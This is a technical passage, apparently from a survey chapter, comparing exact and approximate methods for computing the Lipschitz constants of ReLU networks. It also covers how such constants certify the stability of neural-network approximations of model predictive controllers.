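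The method of Shi and colleagues combines branch and bound with bounds that are fast to compute on a graphics processor. On a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, it proved an upper bound of 12.36 in 16 seconds. LipMIP took 382 seconds to compute the exact value, 12.32.

Exact solvers could be made faster. Jordan and Dimakis let Gurobi use only two threads on an eight-core processor, and Splittgerber notes that ExLipBaB would be easy to run in parallel, since different processors can work on different regions. But faster computation allows only slightly larger networks when the running time grows exponentially with network size. Doubling the wine network from 24 to 48 ReLU units raised ExLipBaB's time from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours, a factor of over 1,000. At that rate, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle fewer than 24 more hidden units in the same time. Tighter bounds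 could help more, because they reduce the number of regions the search has to split.

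## How far off are the fast estimators?

The Lipschitz constant of a network with more than a hundred or so hidden units can usually only be estimated. For smaller networks, the exact constant can be computed and compared with the estimates. Jordan and Dimakis did this in 2020 and found average errors ranging from 42 per cent too low to eleven times too high. The upper bound that came closest on digit classifiers was 4.6 times the exact value on other networks.

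### Seven estimators

Random sampling computes the gradient norm at many random inputs and returns the largest, which is a lower bound on the true constant. CLEVER samples gradients in batches and records the largest norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and returns the estimated upper end. This estimate can be above or below the true constant. A ReLU network's gradient takes only finitely many values, so the batch maxima do not really follow a smooth distribution like the reverse Weibull.

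FastLip and LipLP give upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant over a given region of inputs. FastLip computes an interval for each entry of the gradient, and LipLP solves the linear relaxation of LipMIP's program.

The other three estimators are for the 2-norm constant over the whole input space. The simplest, the product of the layers' norms, is an upper bound. SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux, tightens this product by cutting the network into pieces, one for each hidden layer. It splits the singular values of each inner weight matrix between the two neighbouring pieces, finds the on/off pattern that maximizes the norm of each piece separately, and multiplies the results. This is also an upper bound if the search over patterns is exhaustive. An exhaustive search takes too long beyond about 20 units per layer, so Greedy SeqLip uses gradient ascent instead. Its result is not guaranteed to be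 an upper bound, but it was within 1 per cent of the exhaustive answer wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check.

LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), relies on the fact that a ReLU unit's output never moves in the opposite direction to its input, and never moves further. If the input changes by $\Delta z$ and the output by $\Delta y$, then

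$$\Delta y\,(\Delta z-\Delta y)\ge 0 .$$

A semidefinite program assigns a nonnegative weight to each unit's inequality to minimize the Lipschitz bound that follows from the weighted sum. The minimized bound is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant if all the inequalities are valid.

### The comparison with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis compared all seven estimators with LipMIP's exact values for the infinity-norm constant. They trained 20 networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and tested each on 20 cubes of radius 0.1 around random points. They trained another 20 networks on synthetic data and measured the constant over the whole ten-dimensional unit cube. To create the data, they scattered 2,000 points in this cube, gave 20 of them one of two labels at random, and gave each remaining point the label of the nearest of those 20.

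| Estimator | Guarantee | Average error, digits | Average error, synthetic data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (1,000 inputs) | lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER (512,000 inputs) | none | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP | none in the variant they used | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
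| Greedy SeqLip | none | +120% | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The ranking of the estimators depends on the region. Far more units can switch in the unit cube than in a small region, which widens the intervals of FastLip and LipLP. LipSDP and SeqLip do not use the region, so enlarging it does not make their estimates worse.

CLEVER was too low on average for the digits and too high for the synthetic data, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the constant is used to compute a safe distance, an estimate 42 per cent too low makes that distance 72 per cent too long.

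Without an exact solver, we only know that the constant lies between the best lower bound and the best valid upper bound. Sampling gives the lower bound and LipLP the upper bound. They are within a factor of 2.4 of each other on the digits, but differ by a factor of almost 7 on the synthetic data. LipSDP and SeqLip give smaller values there, but those values are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

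The table lists no guarantee for LipSDP because Jordan and Dimakis ran its "network" variant, which imposes false constraints on pairs of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a small counterexample. Two tanh units with suitable weights approximate a cosine, whose steepest slope is 1, yet the program allows any positive number, however small, as an upper bound. The same happens with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. Dropping the pair constraints makes the bound valid again and can only increase it, so the errors of a valid LipSDP on these networks would have been at least +114 and +39 per cent.

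### Why more samples barely help

CLEVER evaluated 512 times as many gradients as random sampling on the digits, but its average error was only five percentage points smaller. The number of pixels probably explains this. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights of equal size $w$, and the inputs lie in a cube of radius $r$. A well-chosen input moves the unit's value by $784\,rw$ from its value at the centre. At a random input most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is

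$$rw\sqrt{784/3}\approx16\,rw .$$

The largest possible movement is 48 standard deviations. A unit that needs half that movement to switch will almost certainly not switch in a random sample, even one of 512,000 points. With ten input dimensions, the largest movement is only 5.5 standard deviations.

### Was the comparison fair?

LipSDP, SeqLip and the product of layer norms were not designed for the task in the table. They estimate a global constant in the 2-norm, while the exact values are local constants in the infinity-norm. Jordan and Dimakis converted the estimates by multiplying them by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This is valid because the infinity-norm constant is at most $\sqrt d$ times the 2-norm constant, but the full factor is necessary only if all entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. For a gradient with many independent Gaussian entries, the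 factor is already about 25 per cent too large.

By the same inequality, these three estimators overstated the local constant in their own norm by at most the errors in the table. LipSDP overstated it in the 2-norm by at most 114 per cent on the digits and 39 per cent on the synthetic data.

Part of that error comes from comparing a global estimate with a local constant. For the larger MaxMin wine network from the previous section, even a perfect global estimator would overestimate the local constant on a cube of radius 0.1 by 27 per cent.

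For the 1-norm constant, multiplying a 2-norm bound by $\sqrt d$ is a mistake. This constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient, which never exceeds the gradient's 2-norm, so the 2-norm bound already holds. According to their appendix, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the LipSDP and SeqLip estimates by $\sqrt d$ here too, which is 28 for 784 inputs. On 1-norm balls of radius 0.1, they report errors of +16,147 per cent for LipSDP and +16,560 per cent for SeqLip. Dividing the estimates by 28 reduces the errors to about +480 and +495 per cent.

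The published numbers fit this explanation. The ratio of LipSDP's estimate to the exact constant is 76 times as large in the 1-norm results as in the infinity-norm results, and the same is true for SeqLip. This would happen if the same scaled estimates were compared with a smaller exact constant in the 1-norm results. The product of layer norms, with an error of +961 per cent, cannot have gone through the same conversion, because dividing it by 28 would give 0.38 times the exact constant, and an upper bound cannot be smaller than the exact constant.

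On random networks with 16 inputs, removing the unnecessary factor of 4 changes the ranking. LipSDP's error falls from +560 to about +65 per cent and SeqLip's from +773 to about +118 per cent, so both are more accurate than FastLip and LipLP, whose errors are +168 per cent. On the digit classifiers, FastLip and LipLP remain far more accurate, with errors of +43 per cent. A gradient spread evenly over 100 pixels has a 2-norm ten times its largest entry, so a 2-norm bound is a poor substitute for the 1-norm constant of an image classifier.

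### Errors in the Euclidean norm

Splittgerber tests LipSDP more fairly by comparing it with exact global constants in the 2-norm. The interval bound in the table is ExLipBaB's first bound, which resembles FastLip's.

| Network | Exact constant | LipSDP | Interval bound | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abalone, 32 ReLU units | 11.21 | +0.1% ("network") | +36% | +27% |
| abalone, 32 MaxMin units | 4.49 | +97% | +99% | +132% |
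| wine, 24 ReLU units | 1.74 | +6% ("neuron"), −25% ("network") | +175% | +237% |
| wine, 24 MaxMin units | 2.79 | +3% | +297% | +35% |
| wine, 48 MaxMin units | 4.23 | +11% | +498% | +44% |
| bike sharing, 44 ReLU units | 10,802 | −45% ("network") | +93% | +186% |

For MaxMin networks, Splittgerber used an extension of the valid "neuron" variant. Valid versions of LipSDP came within 11 per cent of the exact constant on three networks and gave almost twice the exact constant on a fourth. On the bike-sharing network the valid variants did not converge, so the only LipSDP result was the false bound. Speed is also no reason to use LipSDP on networks this small, since it took 31 seconds on the abalone ReLU network and the exact computation took 21.

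The interval bound is loose here partly because every unit is undecided when the region is the whole space. On bounded regions, the first 2-norm bounds that Bhowmick and colleagues report were too high by 30 per cent for a network with 10 hidden units, 37 per cent for 25, 154 per cent for 45 and 618 per cent for 90.

### Training, width and depth

Jordan and Dimakis also tested the estimators on networks with two inputs. Over 1,000 epochs of training, they computed the exact constant every 25 epochs, and the estimates moved further and further from it. In a separate test with two hidden layers, widening the layers raised the exact constant only slightly, but the fast estimators' absolute errors kept growing. Adding hidden layers of 20 units made the estimates rise exponentially. Each trend comes from a single synthetic dataset.

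Scaman and Virmaux had found a similar effect of depth in the 2-norm, also using two inputs and layers of 20 units. With so few inputs, a fine grid of sample points should give an estimate close to the true constant.

| Hidden layers | Grid search | Largest gradient on the dataset | SeqLip | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 7.10 | 6.77 | 72.9 | 134 |
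| 6 | 6.51 | 5.40 | 130 | 295 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

With nine hidden layers, SeqLip's bound is 144 times the grid value, and the product is more than 1,100 times the grid value. The lower bounds are much closer but unreliable. Simulated annealing, a randomized search for the steepest point, found only 5.77 on the deepest network, a third of the grid value.

The product grows so quickly because it assumes that each layer's most stretched output lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. A ReLU layer can improve this alignment only by switching off units. Scaman and Virmaux calculate the best alignment this allows between two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The optimum keeps the units for which $u_iv_i$ is positive, and for wide layers the sum of those products approaches $1/\pi$. If each matrix had one dominant direction and these directions were random,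 SeqLip would improve on the product by a factor of $\pi$ per hidden layer, or about 30,000 for nine layers. In the table it improves by a factor of 7.8, so the trained weights are far from this ideal case.

### What theory predicts for random networks

Networks with random weights are the starting point of training, and mathematicians can calculate how large their Lipschitz constants are. Dirksen and colleagues consider $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units, no biases, and Gaussian weights scaled so that signals keep their average size from layer to layer. If the layers are wide enough ($n$ at least of the order of $d\,h^6\ln(eh)$), then with high probability the global constant is, up to fixed factors,

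$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eh)}\ \text{ for } 1\le p<2,\qquad d^{\,1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eh)}\ \text{ for } 2\le p\le\infty .$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies the value of this formula by only 1.8. The same change multiplies the product of layer norms by about 11,600, because each added $n\times n$ weight matrix has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2$, by standard results on random matrices. The product also grows like $\sqrt n$ because of the output weights, whereas the true constant does not depend on the width. So even before training, the product overestimates the true constant by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

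Sampling is much more accurate for some norms than for others. For $p\ge2$, Dirksen and colleagues prove that the gradient at any single fixed input is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eh)}$ of the constant. In the 1-norm, one gradient is not enough because it resembles a Gaussian vector, whose largest entry grows like $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, while the constant grows like $\sqrt d$. For 784 inputs these growth terms are about 3.7 and 28, so sampling could miss most of the constant, although unknown fixed factors make the shortfall uncertain.

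With random biases, the gap between the proven upper and lower bounds is larger. The lower bounds still hold, but for common bias distributions the 2-norm upper bound becomes $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt h+\sqrt{\ln n})$, up to a fixed factor. None of these results covers trained networks.

### Errors that come from ignoring the biases

The product of layer norms, SeqLip with an exhaustive search and the valid form of LipSDP all allow every unit's slope to take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the other units, so none of them can return less than the all-patterns bound. For the running example from the first section, whose 2-norm constant is √2, all three return at least 2.

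These global methods also ignore the biases, which can cause large errors even with one hidden layer. Take

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_i)\big).$$

If every $b_i$ is 0 and every $c_i$ is 1, all the terms rise together between 0 and 1, and the constant is $k$. If the intervals from $b_i$ to $c_i$ do not overlap, the constant is 1, and if $b_i=c_i$ for every $i$, it is 0. A valid bound that depends only on the weights must be at least $k$ in all three cases. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that biases alone can change the constant between 0 and a value proportional to the width, and argues that the resulting errors multiply across layers. FastLip and LipLP use the biases, which is one reason for their advantage on small regions.

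The product of layer norms also depends on how the weights are scaled, but this weakness is easier to fix. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product but not the function. Extreme factors can make the product arbitrarily large, and a search can find factors that make it smaller. On a digit classifier with layers of 100 units, Kuang and colleagues used such a search to reduce the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP that works through the layers one at a time, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone thus achieved just over half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time. Nobody has computed the exact constant of this network, so it is unknown how far 17.88 is from it.

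### Newer estimators and larger networks

Several of the estimators in the 2020 comparison now have better versions. Shi and colleagues improved on FastLip's intervals with the method described in the previous section. Pauli and colleagues supplied the corrected constraints for LipSDP. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) replaces LipSDP's single large constraint with one small constraint per layer and covers convolutional networks. Ebihara and colleagues adapted semidefinite bounds to a local region.

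Even the product of layer norms can be useful if training keeps it small. Kuang and colleagues trained networks under a limit on this product, using cosine and sine activations instead of ReLU. For most of the limits they tested on classification, these networks reached a lower training objective than networks built with four more elaborate methods. The large errors measured on ordinary networks therefore need not apply to networks trained under a limit on the estimate.

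Jordan and Dimakis hoped that accuracy measured on small networks would carry over to larger ones. The evidence gives this little support, since the errors changed several-fold between two kinds of small network and grew with depth. On large networks, one can only compare upper bounds with the steepest gradient anyone has found. For a digit classifier with ten convolutional layers, Scaman and Virmaux obtained 4.5 million from the product of layer norms and 820,000 from Greedy SeqLip, while simulated annealing found a gradient of norm 108. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two upper estimates were 36 million and 5.5 million, and Scaman and Virmaux reported no lower bound.

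## What have exact values been used for?

Jordan and Dimakis used exact Lipschitz constants to study how training and architecture affect a network's sensitivity. Fast estimators are poorly suited to this because their errors grow during training. Control engineers use exact constants to prove that a small network can safely replace a controller that needs more computation.

### The constant during training

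Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with two inputs, hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units, and two outputs. The training data were 256 points in the unit square, and each point took the label of the nearest of 20 randomly labelled points, as in their ten-dimensional data. Every 25 epochs, they used LipMIP to compute the network's Lipschitz constant over the square.

Exact values have been used to compare ordinary training with three alternatives. Two penalize large weights, one using their 1-norm and the other their 2-norm. The third, adversarial training, shifts every training point by 0.1 in each coordinate, in the direction that increases the loss, and trains on the shifted points. The Lipschitz constant rose during training. Adversarial training kept it lowest, while the 2-norm penalty pushed it above the level of ordinary training, which surprised the authors.

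The Lipschitz constant rises because the usual training loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows. Where that lead is $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose two points with different labels are 0.05 apart and the correct class leads by 3 at each. The difference between the two scores then changes by 6 over a distance of 0.05, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 120. If both leads grow to 6, the loss at each point falls from 0.049 to 0.0025, and the constant must be at least 240.

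Adversarial training directly counteracts this. To first order, the shift raises the loss by 0.1 times the 1-norm of the loss's gradient, and the 1-norm of the gradient determines the infinity-norm constant. But lowering the constant this way may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Twenty cells in a unit square are about 0.22 wide on average, so the shift carries many points into a neighbouring cell, which may have the other label. Jordan and Dimakis chose the weight penalties to avoid affecting training accuracy, but they don't say the same of adversarial training.

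A weight penalty has no such direct connection to the constant, because weights can cancel. The network ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(x) has a constant of ½. Deleting its second unit reduces the sum of the squared weights from 3.25 to 2 but doubles the constant. We don't know whether something like this happened in the experiment. The comparison used one dataset and one architecture, apparently with one network per training scheme, so a different random start might have reversed the order. A convincing test would need several datasets and many starts for each penalty strength.

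Two-dimensional data may also be a poor guide to images. Pictures of a 1 and a 7 almost always differ by nearly the full brightness range in some pixel, so their distance in the infinity-norm is close to 1. If the correct digit's score leads the other's by 3 on each picture, the difference between the two scores changes by 6 over that distance, which requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 6.

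### Width, depth and random weights

For the width and depth experiments, Jordan and Dimakis used 300 points, ten of them with random labels, and trained the networks for 200 epochs without penalties. The exact Lipschitz constant rose only slightly with width, which is consistent with Dirksen and colleagues' result for random networks.

Jordan and Dimakis also conclude that the constant is much more sensitive to depth than to width, but the exponential growth they describe is in the estimates. In the similar experiment by Scaman and Virmaux, the grid-search values were almost equal for three and six hidden layers and less than three times as large for nine. Some growth with depth seems real, but much of the apparent growth probably comes from the estimators. Because the number of epochs was fixed, deeper networks may also have fitted the data more closely by the end of training.

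Jordan and Dimakis also computed the constants of 5,000 untrained networks, each with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output. They did this over the very large cube that they used to approximate global constants. The 1-norm constants were much more tightly concentrated than the infinity-norm constants. Part of this difference is due to scale, because the infinity-norm constant is a sum over ten entries of the gradient and can be ten times as large.

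The weights followed He initialization, which in its original form sets all biases to zero. With zero biases, LipMIP would have returned the all-patterns bound instead of the true constant. The large cube suggests that the biases were not zero, since a network without biases would not need one.

### Replacing a controller with a network

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard method for controlling systems such as chemical plants and vehicles. At every time step, the controller uses a model of the system to solve an optimization problem for the best sequence of control moves over the next few steps, within the system's limits. It then applies only the first move. When the model is linear and the objective is quadratic, this first move is a continuous piecewise linear function $u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x)$ of the system's state $x$.

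Solving the optimization problem can take too long for a fast system, and a table of all the control law's linear pieces can be too large to store. Engineers therefore train a small ReLU network $u_{\mathrm{NN}}$ to imitate the control law. The network is quick to evaluate, but the proof that MPC brings the system to rest does not apply to it.

Fabiani and Goulart, in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, recover the guarantee by treating the network's error $e(x)=u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x)-u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x)$ as a disturbance:

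$$x_{\text{next}}=Ax+B\,u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x)+B\,e(x).$$

They need two numbers, the largest error and the Lipschitz constant of the error. A system with a single state shows why the largest error alone is not enough. Let $x_{\text{next}}=1.2x+u$, and let the MPC law be $u=-0.7x$ near zero, so that the state halves at every step. Suppose the network's error is $0.8x$ for $|x|\le0.01$, 0.008 for larger $x$, and −0.008 for smaller $x$. The error never exceeds 0.008 in size, and the state quickly gets close to zero. But within 0.01 of zero the state grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, and from a positive start it settles at 0.016 instead of 0.

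If the error is zero at the origin and has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $|e(x)|\le L|x|$. The next state is at most $(0.5+L)|x|$ in absolute value, so the state shrinks to zero whenever $L<0.5$.

The general proof has the same two stages. Far from the origin, it uses the optimal cost $V(x)$ of the MPC problem, which falls at every step under the exact law. With the network in control,

$$V(x_{\text{next}})\le\gamma V(x)+L_V\|B\,e(x)\|_2,$$

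where $\gamma<1$ and $L_V$ is a Lipschitz constant of $V$. A small enough largest error therefore drives the state into a small neighbourhood of the origin. There the MPC law is linear, and the state converges to the origin if the error's Lipschitz constant is below

$$\vartheta=\frac{-\lambda\ln\lambda}{s'\varsigma}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the state decays under the exact law, and $s'$ and $\varsigma$ are constants of the system. In the one-state example, $\lambda=0.5$ and both constants are 1, so the limit is 0.35. This limit is stricter than 0.5 because the proof replaces $1+a$ by the larger $e^a$, which tightens the limit only slightly when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

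The second stage assumes that the error at the origin is exactly zero, which ordinary training does not ensure. Subtracting the constant $u_{\mathrm{NN}}(0)$ from the network's output fixes this without changing any slope, but it requires recomputing the largest error.

### Computing the two numbers

Both numbers are optimal values of mixed-integer programs. The network part is essentially the same as in LipMIP and also requires general position. The new part encodes the MPC law without listing its pieces. For each constraint of the MPC optimization problem, a binary variable indicates whether it is active (holds with equality). Together with the standard optimality conditions for quadratic programs, these variables determine $u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x)$.

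To find the slope of the law, the program shifts the state by 1 in each coordinate direction, keeps the same constraints active, and records the change in the control move. Suppose the law is $-0.7x$, cut off at −1 and 1. At $x=-2$ the control move is 1 and the upper limit is active. Shifting to $x=-1$ with that limit still active leaves the control move at 1, so the program correctly finds a slope of 0 at $x=-2$. The actual law gives 0.7 at $x=-1$ because it switches pieces between the two points.

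The program subtracts the two Jacobians before taking the norm, so its result can be much smaller than the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. If the law and the network each have a constant of 2, adding them bounds the error's Lipschitz constant by 4, even if the two slopes nearly cancel everywhere.

Fabiani and Goulart tested the MPC encoding alone on seven control problems from the literature. On six of them, it was faster than listing all the pieces. With 729 pieces, it took about 8 seconds per norm instead of 118. On one problem, listing the pieces gave a 1-norm constant of 16.6, while the mixed-integer program gave 16.1. They attribute such differences to approximations in the listing software, because the solver's optimality gap was zero. However, the program also needs upper bounds on its auxiliary variables, and a bound that is too small could cut off the steepest piece even when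 the gap is zero.

### Masses on springs

The main test uses two, three or four masses in a row, connected to each other and to two walls by springs and dampers. The state contains the position and velocity of every mass, and each control move must lie between −1 and 1. The controller plans five steps ahead, and each network was trained on 20,000 samples of the MPC law. Four of the six cases follow, with all values in the infinity-norm.

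| States, control inputs | Hidden layers | Largest error (limit) | Time | Lipschitz constant of the error (limit) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 20–20 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 s | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 s |
| 4, 2 | 20–20 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 s | 0.02 (0.21) | 0.8 s |
| 8, 2 | 30–30 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 s | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 s |
| 8, 3 | 20–20–20 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 s | 0.8 (0.1) | 1,371 s |

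The first three networks meet both conditions. The last one fails the second condition, as does one of the two cases not in the table. Failing a condition does not prove that a controller is unstable. In simulations from 1,000 starting states, the average control cost of the two failing networks was only about 0.001 per cent higher than that of exact MPC.

In the first case, listing all 2,235 pieces of the control law took 122 seconds. The listing took 810 seconds in the second case and did not finish within an hour in the other four.

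A certificate only requires the constant to be below the limit, so the solver could stop as soon as its upper bound falls below that limit. In the third case, a bound 100 times too large would have sufficed. Accuracy mattered only in the first case, where a bound more than about 12 per cent too large would have failed.

The certificate also depends on limits that are less certain than the exact values. Fabiani and Goulart numerically estimated several quantities in the limit on the largest error, so the certificate as a whole is not fully rigorous. They also accepted a guaranteed decrease in $V$ of only 0.01 per cent per step, which makes that limit as loose as possible. The system is also easy to stabilise, because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. In the first two cases, even a network that always outputs zero would meet the first condition, since its error never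 exceeds 1.

### Other networks and other certificates

*Error bounds for maxout neural network approximations of model predictive control* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2023) extends both programs to maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several affine functions. A ReLU unit is the special case with two functions, one of them zero. Maxout networks can represent an MPC law exactly with a simpler architecture than known ReLU constructions, and for such exact networks the programs correctly returned zero for both numbers. Teichrib and Schulze Darup also stress that a low training error cannot replace these values, because training measures the error only at sample points.

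*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) uses Lipschitz constants to extend an error bound from sampled states to all states. Suppose the network's output differs from the MPC law's by at most 0.01 at the samples, and every state is within 0.05 of a sample. If the law and the network each have a Lipschitz constant of 2, the error is at most 0.01 + 0.05 · (2 + 2) = 0.21 everywhere. If the error itself has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, the bound falls to 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.02.

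*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed Integer Programming* certifies stability from the largest error alone, using a mixed-integer program with quadratic terms. Speed remains a problem for all these methods. In *Neural Networks for Control*, Teichrib (2026) names the inefficiency of mixed-integer programming as a main obstacle to wide practical use.

### The control law's own constant is hard to compute

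In June 2026 Li and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of the solution of such a quadratic program, as a function of the state, is APX-hard, so even approximating it within some fixed factor above 1 is NP-hard. Their first proof uses the maximum-cut network from the section on one hidden layer. Minimizing $u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2$ subject to $u_i\ge a_i^\top x$ gives $u_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i^\top x)$. A change of variables then makes every entry of the solution almost equal to the sum of these units, so the squared 2-norm constant is close to $n$ times the size of the largest cut. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the 2-norm constant within any factor below $\sqrt{17/16}\approx1.03$.

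The second proof turns a ReLU network of any depth into a quadratic program. Each hidden unit becomes a variable $z$ that must be at least 0 and at least the unit's input. The program minimizes an objective containing $(z+M)^2$, so $z$ equals the larger of these two values, which is the ReLU output. The constant $M$ must be large enough that raising an early unit's variable cannot lower the total objective by reducing a later unit's term. The hardness result for networks already holds with one input, so the problem remains hard with a single state, for any approximation factor below 22/21.

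The difficulty therefore comes from having many constraints and many decision variables, not many states. If either of the first two numbers is fixed, the constant can be computed in polynomial time. A controller with one input that plans five steps ahead has five decision variables. With 50 constraints, there are at most about 2.4 million sets of active constraints to check, and this number grows quickly with longer plans and more inputs. The run times in the spring example fit this pattern. Adding a second input raised the time to compute the largest error from 13 to 225 seconds, while going from six states to eight with two inputs raised it only from 825 to 1,083 seconds.

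Li and colleagues consider the 2-norm and all the planned moves, whereas Fabiani and Goulart need only the first move in the 1-norm or infinity-norm. This difference does little to make the problem easier. With a single state, all input norms agree, and the network's output is one entry of the solution, so computing the constant of that entry alone is just as hard. However, the hard programs do not come from models of physical systems, and programs that do may be easier.

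The stability certificate also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is computing the control law's constant over all its pieces. Near the origin the MPC law has one known slope, so the second program only has to search over the pieces of the network. Engineers can limit the difficulty of that search by keeping the network small. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) helps them choose a size by giving explicit bounds on the depth and width that suffice for a guaranteed level of performance. These bounds depend on the dimensions and constraint set of the quadratic program, but not explicitly on the number of linear pieces.
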